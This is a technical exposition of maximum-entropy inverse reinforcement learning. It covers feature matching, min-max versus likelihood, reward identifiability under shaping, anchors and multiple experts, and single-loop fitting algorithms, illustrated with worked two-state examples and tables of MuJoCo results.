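Many applications use a reward that is a weighted sum of *features*, r_θ(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a list of measurable quantities. For the driver on the two-lane road, one feature could be 1 for each minute in the fast lane and another could be 1 for each attempt to change lanes. The slope of the reward with respect to each weight is the corresponding feature, so the gradient is the expert's discounted feature totals minus the model's. At the best fit, the gradient is zero, so the modelled driver has the same discounted time in the fast lane and the same discounted number of attempted lane changes as the real one.

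The fitted policy has the same feature totals as the expert, so the two have the same return under every weighted sum of those features. This includes the sum that uses the expert's true weights, even if the analyst has found different ones.

Usually, many policies match the expert's totals, and the fitted policy is the one with the most entropy. All of these policies have the same return under the fitted reward, and the fitted policy has the highest return plus λ times entropy, so none of the others can have more entropy. Ziebart and colleagues started by looking for the most random policy that matches the expert's totals, with the weights θ as penalties for failing to match. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for rewards of this form, this problem and maximizing the likelihood are duals of each other and have the same solution.

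Matching the totals is a weaker condition than matching the probabilities. Suppose the analyst in the two-state example wrongly believes that action a has a reward of 0 in state 2, when the true reward is −0.825, and again fits only θ. The fit gives θ = 0.78, and the model's count of a in state 1 is 6.03, the same as the expert's. But the model takes a with probability 0.78 in state 1 and 0.62 in state 2, rather than the expert's 0.8 and 0.5. It visits state 1 too often and takes a there slightly too rarely, and the two errors cancel in the count. The model is *misspecified*, which means that no reward in the chosen class makes the expert's policy soft-optimal. If every state-action pair had its own feature, all the counts would have to match, and so would the probabilities in every state the expert visits.

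When the reward is a weighted sum of features, L is *concave*, so a search that keeps going uphill can't get stuck at a false peak. Under any fixed policy, return plus entropy is a straight-line function of θ. The soft value is the maximum of these functions over all policies, so it is *convex*, meaning that it curves upward. L is the expert's return, which is also a straight line, minus this convex function, and is therefore concave. The table shows this as a gradient that falls steadily as θ increases.

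When the reward is a neural network, the gradient formula still holds, but concavity and the entropy argument do not. A search that stops where the gradient is zero may therefore not have found the best fit, although Gleave and Toyer say that the method still appears to work well in practice.

### Maximum likelihood and min-max

*Min-max inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best entropy-regularised score. For each candidate reward, an inner search finds the policy with the highest return plus entropy, and an outer search picks the reward that makes the following loss as small as possible:

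(best return plus λ times entropy) − (expert's return)

This formulation omits the expert's entropy because it doesn't depend on the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the formulation as the basis of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning and of generative adversarial imitation learning. The latter trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's.

The first bracket is the soft value of the starting state, so the whole loss is −λL(θ), and minimising it is the same as maximising the expected log-likelihood. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this equivalence for a fixed number of steps and no discount, allowing continuous states and actions. In the *population* (with unlimited data from the expert), the min-max loss equals λ times the negative log-likelihood for every reward, so the two methods choose the same rewards even if the model is misspecified.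 On finite data they still agree if the transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed. The two-state example satisfies both conditions, so the two methods would give the same θ for any record of complete episodes from this expert. If only the starting state is random, the likelihood matches a min-max loss that uses the starting states in the record.

The theorem also covers behavioural cloning. Any policy π defines a reward r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s). In the example, the rewards in state 1 are −0.22 for action a and −1.61 for action b, and both actions get −0.69 in state 2. If all future soft values are 0, then Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s), and the log-sum-exp gives V(s) = λ log 1 = 0. So V = 0 solves the soft Bellman equation, and it is the only solution. The soft-optimal policy for this reward is π itself, so cloning an expert by maximum likelihood is the same as min-max inverse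 reinforcement learning over rewards of this kind. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call these rewards *myopic*, because an expert who pursues one never has to consider the future. This equivalence holds on finite data even when transitions are random.

### What random transitions change

The derivation of L(θ) replaced the expected soft value of the next state with the soft value of the state that the expert actually reached. For a single record this is legitimate only if the next state is certain. Otherwise each step leaves a difference,

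δ_t = V_θ(s_{t+1}) − E[V_θ(s′) | s_t, a_t]

and the discounted log-likelihood of the record, at λ = 1, becomes

Σ γᵗ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) = Σ γᵗ r_θ(s_t, a_t) − V_θ(s₀) − Σ γᵗ⁺¹ δ_t

The last sum measures luck. Suppose the driver is in traffic and tries to leave the slow lane, succeeding with probability 0.7. Let D be the fast lane's soft value minus the slow lane's. Before the attempt, the expected soft value is 0.7D above the slow lane's. A success therefore gives δ = 0.3D and a failure gives δ = −0.7D. The average of δ is 0.7 × 0.3D − 0.3 × 0.7D = 0.

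The average of δ is zero for any state and action, because the environment draws the next state from the same probabilities that define the expected value. This holds however the driver chose the action, and whether or not θ is right. The two methods therefore agree in the population, where data is unlimited. But ten attempts might include eight successes instead of the expected seven, and the average of δ is then 0.8 × 0.3D − 0.2 × 0.7D = 0.1D. Since D depends on θ, this error varies with the reward parameters and can change which θ fits best.

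The min-max loss ignores this term. A driver with eight successes in ten spends more time in the fast lane than the driver's choices alone would predict, and under min-max the extra time counts as evidence that the driver values the fast lane more. The likelihood depends only on what the driver chose in each lane, so it corrects for the luck. On finite data, comparing feature totals gives the gradient of the min-max loss (with its sign reversed), while working one choice at a time gives the gradient of the likelihood. An algorithm that compares recorded totals with the model's is therefore optimizing the min-max loss, even if it is described as maximum likelihood. Gleave and Toyer warn that the substitution fails on a finite sample, though they consider it a reasonable approximation for large ones.

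The same substitution causes more trouble in ordinary reinforcement learning, where Q-values are often learned by minimising the squared error in the Bellman equation. Rawat and Rust show that using the value of the actual next state instead of the expected value adds γ² times the variance of the next state's value to this error. Variance is never negative, so this extra term doesn't average out with more data. In the log-likelihood the difference isn't squared, so positive and negative values can cancel.

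Correcting for luck makes the computation harder. As explained earlier, the min-max loss is always convex in the reward because it is a maximum of straight lines minus a straight line. The leftover term is the soft value of one state minus an average of soft values, so it is a difference between convex functions and can curve either way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a small case in which this term makes the likelihood loss non-convex.

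The expert starts in state x and makes two choices, with a temperature of 1 and no discount. Action a always leads to state y, while action b leads to x or y with equal probability. The first choice gives no reward. At the second, action a gives a reward of θ_x in state x or θ_y in state y, and b gives none. The data consist of one record, in which the expert takes b, lands in y and takes a. The table shows the negative log-likelihood split into the min-max loss and the leftover term for three reward functions, the second of which is the midpoint of the other two.

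| θ_x, θ_y | Min-max loss | Leftover term | Negative log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 4 | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| −1, 3 | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| −4, 2 | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The min-max loss is lower at the midpoint, which is consistent with convexity, but the negative log-likelihood is higher there than at either end, so it isn't convex. A search that starts on one side may therefore have to increase the negative log-likelihood before it can reach a better reward on the other.

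A single record of two choices is an extreme case. The average leftover shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of independent records, so the likelihood from a large log should be close to its convex population version. But there is no general guarantee for logs of ordinary size. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that the likelihood could make better use of limited data when transitions are random, but they leave open whether any algorithm can get that benefit and still be sure of finding the best reward in reasonable time.

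## Choosing among rewards that explain the same behaviour

The likelihood depends on a reward only through its soft-optimal policy, so two rewards with the same policy have equal likelihood no matter how much behaviour is logged. In the two-state example, fitting θ gave a single answer, 0.562, only because the analyst already knew the other three rewards. An analyst who knows none of them must infer four rewards from only two probabilities.

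### Shaping

Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

This change is *shaping*. The expert receives Φ(s) for being in a state and pays back the discounted Φ of the state it moves to. It doesn't affect the soft-optimal policy. If Q and V are the soft values for r, then

r̃(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] + Φ(s) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s)

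Adding Φ(s) to every soft Q-value in a state also adds Φ(s) to their log-sum-exp. So Q + Φ and V + Φ solve the soft Bellman equation for r̃, and the equation has only one solution. The policy doesn't change, because it depends only on Q − V, where Φ(s) cancels.

Conversely, if r₁ and r₂ have the same soft-optimal policy at the same temperature, they differ only by shaping. Equal policies imply that Q₁ − V₁ = Q₂ − V₂ for every state and action, so Φ = V₂ − V₁ also equals Q₂ − Q₁. Subtracting one soft Bellman equation from the other then gives r₂ − r₁ = Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]. Kang credits this result for economists' models of choice to Magnac and Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), and the entropy version to Cao and colleagues. *Identification of discrete choice dynamic programming models with nonparametric distribution of unobservables* adds that the ambiguity remains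 even if the analyst knows the exact distribution of the expert's private shocks.

Cao and colleagues write the whole set of solutions in one formula. At λ = 1, the rewards that fit a policy π are

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

with one reward for each function v, and v turns out to be that reward's soft value. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and the n values of v make up the difference.

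A restricted class of rewards may contain less of this freedom. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights are ambiguous only if some combination of the features is a shaping term (or is zero wherever the expert goes). The min-max loss is flat in the weight directions that give such combinations and curved in all others. θ had a unique best value because no shaping term changes the reward for a in state 1 without changing any of the other three rewards.

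Setting v = 0 gives log π, the myopic reward from the comparison with behavioural cloning. Every policy that gives each action some probability is soft-optimal for its own log π, so unless the reward is restricted, no such policy can count as evidence against soft-optimality.

### What the choice changes

Suppose the analyst in the two-state example knows the expert's probabilities exactly and considers three rewards. The first is log π, the second uses v(1) = 1 and v(2) = 0, and the third, which is the true reward, gives action b a reward of 0 in both states. All three imply that the expert takes action a with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2.

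We now swap where the actions lead in state 1, so that a leads to state 2 and b leads back to state 1. State 2 is unchanged. The last column shows how often the expert would then take a in state 1 under each reward.

| Reward | a in state 1 | b in state 1 | a in state 2 | b in state 2 | Prediction after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| log π | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0.80 |
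| v = (1, 0) | −0.123 | −0.609 | −1.593 | −0.693 | 0.45 |
| b worth 0 | 0.562 | 0 | −0.825 | 0 | 0.49 |

The predictions differ because the rewards explain the same preference differently. In state 1 the expert's log-odds of a over b are log 4 = 1.386. Under log π, all of this is a difference in immediate reward. Under the true reward, only 0.562 is immediate, and the other 0.825 comes from a leading to state 1, the more valuable state. After the swap, b leads there instead. State 1 is still worth 0.69 more than state 2, or 0.62 after discounting, which exceeds a's immediate advantage of 0.562, so the expert slightly prefers b.

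Other choices of v can give any predicted probability strictly between 0 and 1. A perfect record of the old behaviour therefore gives no information by itself about what the expert will do in state 1 after the swap.

When the reward is log π, the soft value of every state is zero whatever the transition dynamics, so the soft-optimal policy is π in every environment. Recovering log π therefore gives no more than cloning the policy. It lacks the main advantage a reward is supposed to have over a clone, that it can be optimised again to get new behaviour when the environment changes.

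Shaping is harmless in the old environment but not in the new one because the reward r(s, a) contains an average over next states under the *old* transitions. Once the transitions change, this average no longer matches what happens. In the original version of shaping, which Cao and colleagues trace to a 1999 paper by Ng and others, the added term depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it cancels under any transitions. Making the reward depend on the next state too would keep the shaping term harmless, but it wouldn't reveal the right v. The second reward in the table, rewritten this way, would give the same prediction as log π, 0.80.

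Any of these rewards is enough to imitate the expert in the original environment. Predicting behaviour in a different environment or, as Skalse and Abate stress, understanding the expert's motives requires information from outside the log.

### Fixing one action's reward

Economists usually assume that they know the reward for one action in each state, the *anchor action*. Kang gives the example of replacing the engine in Rust's study of bus engines, where the analyst specifies the replacement cost in advance. In other applications, the anchor might be leaving the market or buying nothing.

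Suppose the anchor in the two-state example is b, with a reward of 0. Its soft Q-value is then just the discounted soft value of the next state, and it also equals V(s) + log π(b | s). Therefore

V(s) = −log π(b | s) + γ E[V(s′) | s, b]

This equation is linear and contains no unknown rewards. It has one solution, by the same contraction argument as before. In state 2, action b leads back to state 2, so V(2) = 0.693 + 0.9 V(2), which gives V(2) = 6.93. In state 1, V(1) = 1.609 + 0.9 × 6.93 = 7.85. The remaining rewards follow from the general formula with v = V:

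- r(1, a) = −0.223 + 7.85 − 0.9 × 7.85 = 0.562
- r(2, a) = −0.693 + 6.93 − 0.9 × 7.85 = −0.825

These are the true values. The reasoning behind the equation is that an expert who rarely takes the anchor action, which is known to be worth 0, must have better options, so the state is valuable.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is correct for the old environment, where every anchor fits equally well, but misleading for forecasts. If the analyst had fixed the reward of a at 0 instead of the reward of b, the same calculation would have put b's reward at −1.809 in state 1 and −0.423 in state 2. This reward also fits the expert exactly, but after the swap it predicts that the expert will choose a in state 1 with probability 0.88, when the true probability is 0.49.

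The analyst needs to know how the anchor's reward varies between states, but not its overall level. If b were really worth 3 in both states, every recovered reward would be 3 too low and the forecasts would still be right. But if replacing an engine costs more in winter, perhaps because the garage is short of staff, and the analyst enters one price for the whole year, the recovered cost of running an old engine will also be wrong. The mistake can't be detected from the log. Several later methods for fitting soft values rely on an anchor and have the same problem.

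### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another approach is to assume that the expert cares about where it is and not about what it does there. The reward is then r(s), and any preference between two actions must come from where they lead:

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = γ (E[V(s′) | s, a] − E[V(s′) | s, b])

The assumption that reward depends only on the state can conflict with the data, unlike an anchor. In the two-state example, each action leads to the same next state from either state, so under this assumption the log-odds of choosing a over b should be 0.9 × (V(1) − V(2)) in both. They are 1.386 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, so no state-only reward fits. If the expert had taken a with probability 0.8 in both states, V(1) − V(2) would have been 1.54, and the reward would have been 1.54 higher in state 1 than in state 2.

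Cao and colleagues show that if a state-only reward fits the expert's behaviour, it is unique up to a constant if and only if the constant functions are the only functions of the state whose expected next value doesn't depend on the expert's action in any state. The expert's choices can't affect such functions one step ahead, so they carry no information about them.

When transitions are deterministic, one can check the condition by drawing a graph that links two states if the expert can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The reward is unique if these links connect all the states, directly or through others. For example, if a trader always buys one day and sells the next, no choice of action can turn a buying day into a selling day, so the two kinds of day are never linked. Adding c to the reward on every buying day and subtracting c/γ on every selling day then does not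 change the trader's behaviour, because the discounted loss tomorrow cancels the gain today. With random transitions, the same check works if each state offers at least as many distinct actions as there are possible next states.

Even when these conditions hold, the assumption rules out some rewards. The driver on the two-lane road loses 0.5 for the effort of each lane change, and a reward that depends only on the state cannot include that loss.

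### What adversarial training recovers

*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, the method that Fu and colleagues tested on the disabled ant, tries to learn the split between reward and shaping from the data. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from those of a learner, while the learner tries to fool it. The classifier gives each transition a score of the form

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

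where g is meant to be the reward and h the soft value. Its estimate of the probability that the expert made the transition is exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a | s)), with π the learner's current policy.

Kang shows that once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the best possible classifier always outputs 1/2, which requires exp(f) = π(a | s), or f = log π(a | s). So even perfect adversarial training yields only the expert's log-probabilities, which a clone already provides. Any further information about the reward must come from the form of the score.

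This form is enough to recover the true reward up to a constant under four conditions. The true reward and g must depend only on the state, transitions must be deterministic, the links described above must connect all the states (with each state reachable from some state, possibly itself), and training must reach the exact equilibrium. Then h equals the soft value plus some constant c, and g equals the true reward plus (1 − γ)c. Kang shows that each condition is necessary to the argument. For example, if g may depend on the action, all the shaped rewards become possible again.

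Random transitions cause two problems. First, the score depends on the state that the expert happened to reach, but log π(a | s) doesn't, so the classifier may be unable to match log π(a | s). A later variant fixes this by replacing h(s′) with its expected value under a learned model of the transitions. Second, even with this fix, the reward is ambiguous unless the actions vary the transition probabilities enough. Cao and colleagues also found that Fu and colleagues had not stated precisely what the expert's choice of actions must be like, and that their original condition was too weak on some readings. For example, if each state had only one available action, the record of the expert's behaviour would contain no information about the reward, even if every state were linked to every other.

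### Watching the expert in more than one setting

The swap in the two-state example caused trouble because the analyst had to predict its effect. If the analyst can watch the expert both before and after, the swap becomes useful. Each setting has its own unknown soft values, but the reward is the same, so the two formulas for it must agree:

log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)]

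There is one linear equation for each state and action, and two unknowns for each state. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn these equations into a test that a computer can run before anyone collects data. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the matrix of the unknowns' coefficients has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states and the *rank* is the number of equations that aren't redundant. For the two-state example before and after the swap, the rank is the required 3, so only the true reward and constant shifts of it fit both the old and the new behaviour.

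Observing a second expert with a different discount can help identify the reward, just as observing one under different transitions can. An expert with a discount of 0 ignores the future, so their log-odds depend only on immediate rewards. Comparing these with a patient expert's log-odds separates immediate reward from future value in the patient expert's preference. Rolland and colleagues prove that two discounts in one environment identify a reward under exactly the same condition on transitions as a single expert whose reward depends only on the state. The second expert therefore replaces the assumption that the reward doesn't depend on the action. The two-state example meets the condition on transitions.

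A deadline can also help identify the reward, because an expert with one step left has no future to consider and its choices show the differences in immediate reward. With the true reward and no extra reward at the end, the two-state expert would take a in state 1 with probability 0.64 on the last step and 0.76 on the one before, compared with 0.80 when there is no deadline. The increase as more steps remain shows how much of the preference for a comes from reaching state 1. Cao and colleagues prove that choices recorded under a deadline can identify a reward that stays the same over time, up to a constant. In a deterministic environment, it is enough that the expert can stay in its starting state, can reach every other state, and has at least one more step than the shortest route to the farthest state.

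These methods depend on the reward being the same in both settings. Two drivers in different cities may differ in taste as well as in traffic, and solving the equations would then treat the difference in taste as a difference in future value. If the two settings are too similar, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank test is unreliable when the analyst has only estimates of the transition probabilities, and they derive a separate condition for that case.

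Some ambiguity remains no matter how many experts are observed. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes independently of everything else in the model. A driver who loves sunshine and one who doesn't care about it will make the same choices, because neither can affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that a variable like this always prevents full identification of the reward. Economic models often treat stock prices and customer demand the same way. But a taste for sunshine doesn't affect predictions of the driver's choices as long as the weather stays beyond the driver's control. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition, under which data from two experts are enough to find the best policy in a third environment even though the reward remains ambiguous.

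### Preferring simple rewards

With only one expert, the analyst can still prefer a simple explanation. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) applies this idea to rewards that may change over time, such as those of an animal that explores until it gets thirsty and then heads for water. Such rewards are more ambiguous because the analyst has a new v to choose at every step.

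Their first rule picks a reward that changes as few times as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending an interval for as long as a single constant reward can explain it, then starting a new one. This greedy procedure provably finds the minimum number of changes. The second rule assumes that the reward at every step is a mixture of a few unknown features, so a table with the rewards at each step as its columns has low rank. Minimising the rank is hard, so they minimise the sum of the table's singular values, a standard convex substitute.

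They tested the second rule on a five-by-five grid with a home square and a water square. Each method learned from the expert's exact policy on the open grid, then predicted the expert's behaviour on grids with new walls or with sticky squares. The scores are log-likelihoods, so values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
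| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy with a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward came close to the best possible score on both grids. On the grid with walls, both older methods did worse than keeping the old policy. A poorly chosen reward can therefore transfer worse than a cloned policy, even though transfer is the usual argument for learning a reward. The test suited the low-rank rule because the true reward was a mixture of only two features.

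Choosing the simplest reward is also unreliable when the analyst has to estimate the policy from records. In a separate test of the first rule, the true reward changed five times in 50 steps. The algorithm needed 8 million recorded trajectories to find all five changes reliably. With 1 million it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 only 1.1. The algorithm allows for estimation error by accepting any reward that approximately fits the probabilities, so with less data a simpler but wrong history becomes acceptable.

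### Picking the smallest reward

An analyst who has no anchor, no second setting and no reason to expect a simple structure can still choose a reward by a fixed rule. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose the v that minimises the average squared reward, weighting each state-action pair by how often the expert visits it in the long run. Exactly one reward satisfies this rule, so we can ask how quickly an estimate approaches it as data accumulate. That question would be meaningless if the target could be any of infinitely many rewards.

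In the two-state example, the expert spends 4/7 of its time taking a in state 1 and 1/7 on each of the other three state-action pairs. The least-squares reward is 0.345 for a and −0.646 for b in state 1, and −0.564 for a and −0.169 for b in state 2. This reward reproduces the expert's probabilities before the swap exactly, but after the swap it predicts a in state 1 with probability 0.68, when the true probability is 0.49.

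Belomestny and colleagues state that their rule selects a representative from the compatible rewards but doesn't remove the ambiguity. Adding a penalty on reward size to the likelihood similarly selects among these rewards without new evidence about the expert. In the example, the least-squares rule doesn't select the true reward because its average square is 0.28, compared with 0.18 for the selected reward. Nothing in the expert's behaviour suggests that its rewards should be small.

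## Fitting the reward by alternating with policy updates

After deciding how to choose among equivalent rewards, the analyst still has to find the best-fitting parameters θ. The most direct approach is to start from a guess, compute how a soft-optimal expert would behave under that reward, and adjust the reward wherever this differs from the expert's recorded behaviour. These methods differ mainly in how much of the behaviour they recompute before each adjustment.

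### Solving the model before every step

In the *nested* method, an inner loop repeats the substitution in the soft Bellman equation until the soft values stop changing. An outer loop then takes one step in θ along the gradient of the likelihood, and the inner loop starts again with the new reward. Rust fitted the bus-engine model this way, and economists call the method the *nested fixed-point algorithm*.

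In the two-state example with only θ unknown, the gradient at θ = 0 is 2.80. With a step size of 0.1, the first update moves θ to 0.28, and the next four move it to 0.43, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.55, close to the true value of 0.562.

This is fast with two states. But the number of rounds needed to cut the error in the soft values a thousandfold rises from 66 when γ = 0.9 to 688 when γ = 0.99. Each round covers every state and action, and six state variables with ten values each make a million states. A robot with continuous joint angles has no finite list of states, so its inner loop becomes a full run of reinforcement learning for every step in θ. Kang describes the nested method as statistically efficient, which means it makes about the best possible use of the data, but it needs the transition probabilities and takes too much computation with many state variables.

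### One policy update for each reward step

A small step in θ changes the soft-optimal policy only slightly, so most of the previous solution is still good. Zeng and colleagues take advantage of this with a *single-loop* algorithm, which improves the policy once and then moves the reward once. It starts from any parameters θ₀ and policy π₀ and repeats five steps:

1. Evaluate the current policy π_k. This means computing the soft Q-values under the current reward for an expert who will follow π_k from the next state on, which may not be the best policy for that reward.
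2. Improve the policy by making π_{k+1}(a | s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)).
3. Draw one recorded trajectory from the expert and generate one by running π_{k+1}.
4. Add up γᵗ ∇r_θ(s_t, a_t) along each trajectory, and subtract the policy's total from the expert's to get g_k.
5. Set θ_{k+1} = θ_k + αg_k, where α is the step size.

If the reward stayed fixed, repeating the first two steps would converge to the soft-optimal policy. The exact gradient compares the expert with that policy, but the algorithm uses π_{k+1} in its place. Because the policy lags behind the reward, this substitution biases g_k, and the bias does not average out over many steps. Using single trajectories also adds noise to g_k, but this does average out.

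The bias is small in the two-state example. Suppose the policy starts at 50–50 in both states, and exact averages replace the sampled trajectories. After one improvement at θ = 0, the policy takes action a with probability 0.592 in state 1 and 0.389 in state 2, compared with soft-optimal probabilities of 0.590 and 0.386. The two methods then make almost the same update to θ.

| Reward steps taken | θ, nested method | θ, single loop |
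| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

From the second step on, the single loop is slightly ahead because its policy lags. The policy still takes action a too rarely in state 1, so the expert's preference for action a looks stronger than it is.

The algorithm is easier to run in this example than in most problems, because with two states we can evaluate a policy exactly. In a large problem, this first step takes a long computation, and a practical program can only approximate it. For simulated robots, Zeng and colleagues replaced the first two steps with *soft actor-critic*, a standard algorithm that trains one neural network to estimate soft Q-values and another to choose actions based on them. Their program trains both networks for ten episodes before each reward step, continuing from where the previous round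 ended. The step size for the reward network is one thirtieth of that for the other two.

### What the guarantee needs

The policy can stay close to soft-optimal for the current reward if the reward changes slowly enough. Each policy improvement multiplies the error in the soft Q-values by at most γ, while each reward step adds error in proportion to its size. If the steps are small and similar in size, the error settles at a level proportional to the step size. Zeng and colleagues set the step size to α = α₀/K^σ, where K is the planned number of iterations and σ is between 0 and 1, so longer runs take smaller steps.

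The proof rests on two assumptions. One is *ergodicity*, which means that under any policy, the process can get from any state to any other, doesn't cycle with a fixed period, and has a starting state whose influence decays geometrically. This ensures that similar policies visit the states with similar frequencies, so a policy that lags slightly gives a gradient that is only slightly wrong. A trader who always buys one day and sells the next violates the assumption, as does any task with a permanent ending. I doubt that such violations matter much, since discounted visit counts change smoothly with the policy even without ergodicity.

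The other assumption is that the gradient of the reward with respect to θ is bounded and changes smoothly. If the bound is L_r, then a change in θ can't move any soft Q-value by more than L_r/(1 − γ) times the size of the change, which limits how far the policy can fall behind in one step. Smoothness prevents the slope of the likelihood from changing abruptly within a step, so a short gradient step doesn't overshoot. A weighted sum of bounded features satisfies both conditions, but the neural networks in the experiments don't, because their units have a kink at zero.

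Under these assumptions and with σ = 1/2, the largest gap between log π_{k+1} and the log of the soft-optimal policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√K when averaged over the run, and so does the squared gradient of L. Halving either average therefore takes four times as many iterations. With larger steps, θ would change too fast for the policy to stay close to the soft-optimal one, while with smaller steps θ might not move far enough in K iterations.

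A small gradient means only that θ is near a *stationary point*, where small changes no longer improve the likelihood. With a neural-network reward, that point may be a poor local maximum, but with a weighted sum of features, where L is concave, it is a global maximum. Even then, the theorem doesn't determine which reward the algorithm reaches among several related by shaping. The theorem also assumes exact soft Q-values in the first step, so it doesn't cover the version that uses soft actor-critic.

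In 2022, Zeng and colleagues tested that version on five walking and running tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with a single expert trajectory per task. Their baselines included behavioural cloning, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and f-IRL, which adjusts a state-only reward until the learner visits each state about as often as the expert does. The scores are average returns over six runs.

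| Task | Cloning | GAIL | f-IRL | Single loop, state-only reward | Single loop, state-action reward | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-cheetah | −2 | 3,302 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

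Cloning failed badly, and its score on Ant rose only to 1,033 with ten trajectories. The comparison with f-IRL is much closer. On Hopper, for example, the state-action version leads f-IRL by 47 points, which is less than its own spread of 287 between runs.

They also repeated the test on the ant with two disabled legs. The single loop had recovered a state-only reward from the healthy ant, and an agent trained on that reward scored 188. Agents trained on the rewards from f-IRL and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning scored 156 and 130, and one trained on the true reward scored 320. The single loop's reward was the best of the three learned rewards, but its agent still scored about 40% lower than the agent trained on the true reward.

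### Very wide neural networks

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extend this guarantee in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*. They allow approximate soft Q-values and prove convergence to a global optimum even when the reward is a neural network.

The reward and soft Q-values come from networks with one hidden layer of m units, where m is very large. In such a network, moving each weight slightly from its random starting value is enough to change the output, and the output is almost linear in the weights over such short distances. Fitting the reward is then nearly the same as fitting a weighted sum of features drawn at random at the start, so the problem is nearly concave. The departure from concavity shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

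The analysis covers two algorithms based on soft Q-learning, which moves an estimated Q-value towards the reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state. The first algorithm takes k + 2 Q-learning steps before the reward step of round k. The second is a true single loop, with one Q-learning step per reward step. The bound on the average squared gradient falls as K^(−1/4) for the first and K^(−1/8) for the second, plus an error that disappears only as m grows.

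These rates are very slow. Halving the bound for the single loop takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many iterations, compared with four times when the soft Q-values are exact. The other algorithm needs only 16 times as many rounds, but its rounds keep getting longer, so it also needs 256 times as many Q-learning steps. By these bounds, the single loop saves no Q-learning steps and needs far more reward steps. Bounds like these are often pessimistic, so the algorithms may compare differently in practice.

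The proof also assumes that the soft Bellman update remains a contraction for the approximate network, and that the visited state-action pairs don't cluster where the hidden units switch on and off. To get from the best likelihood to the true reward, Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward of one action is already known, much as economists do with an anchor. Their formula for the number of demonstrations has m² in the denominator, by which a very wide network would need almost no data, so it can't be a sensible guide to practice.

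They tested their program on four MuJoCo tasks, with one expert trajectory each. It scored 5,075 on half-cheetah, where the expert scored 5,098, and 4,920 on Ant, where the expert scored 5,926. But its reward network had two layers of only 64 units, and it again used soft actor-critic instead of the algorithm in the proof. The scores are therefore evidence that the practical method works, but they provide little evidence about the theorem.

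### Working from a fixed log

All of these algorithms try out the current policy in the environment, which is unacceptable if the expert is a physician, because the policy would be tested on patients. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) instead learn a model P̂ of the transition probabilities and run the single loop inside it. The transitions used to learn the model needn't come from the expert.

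A learned model can make an unfamiliar action look better than it is. A penalty U(s, a), added to the reward, discourages the policy from exploiting such errors. It is more negative where the model's predictions are less certain. In one version, several neural networks each predict the next state and a variance, and the penalty is minus the largest of these variances.

The algorithm maximises a stand-in for the likelihood, L̂(θ), which is the expert's recorded return (including the penalties) minus the soft value of the starting state in the model. It differs from the likelihood because the expert moved through the real world and the soft values come from the model:

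L(θ) − L̂(θ) = γ/(1 − γ) × E_expert[Σ V_θ(s′)(P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a))]

If no soft value exceeds C_v in absolute value, the gap is at most γC_v/(1 − γ) times the model's average error on the state-action pairs that the expert visits. The error for one pair is the sum of |P̂ − P| over next states. The model can therefore be inaccurate on pairs the expert never visits without widening this gap. The number of recorded transitions needed to guarantee a gap of a given size grows as the inverse square of that size.

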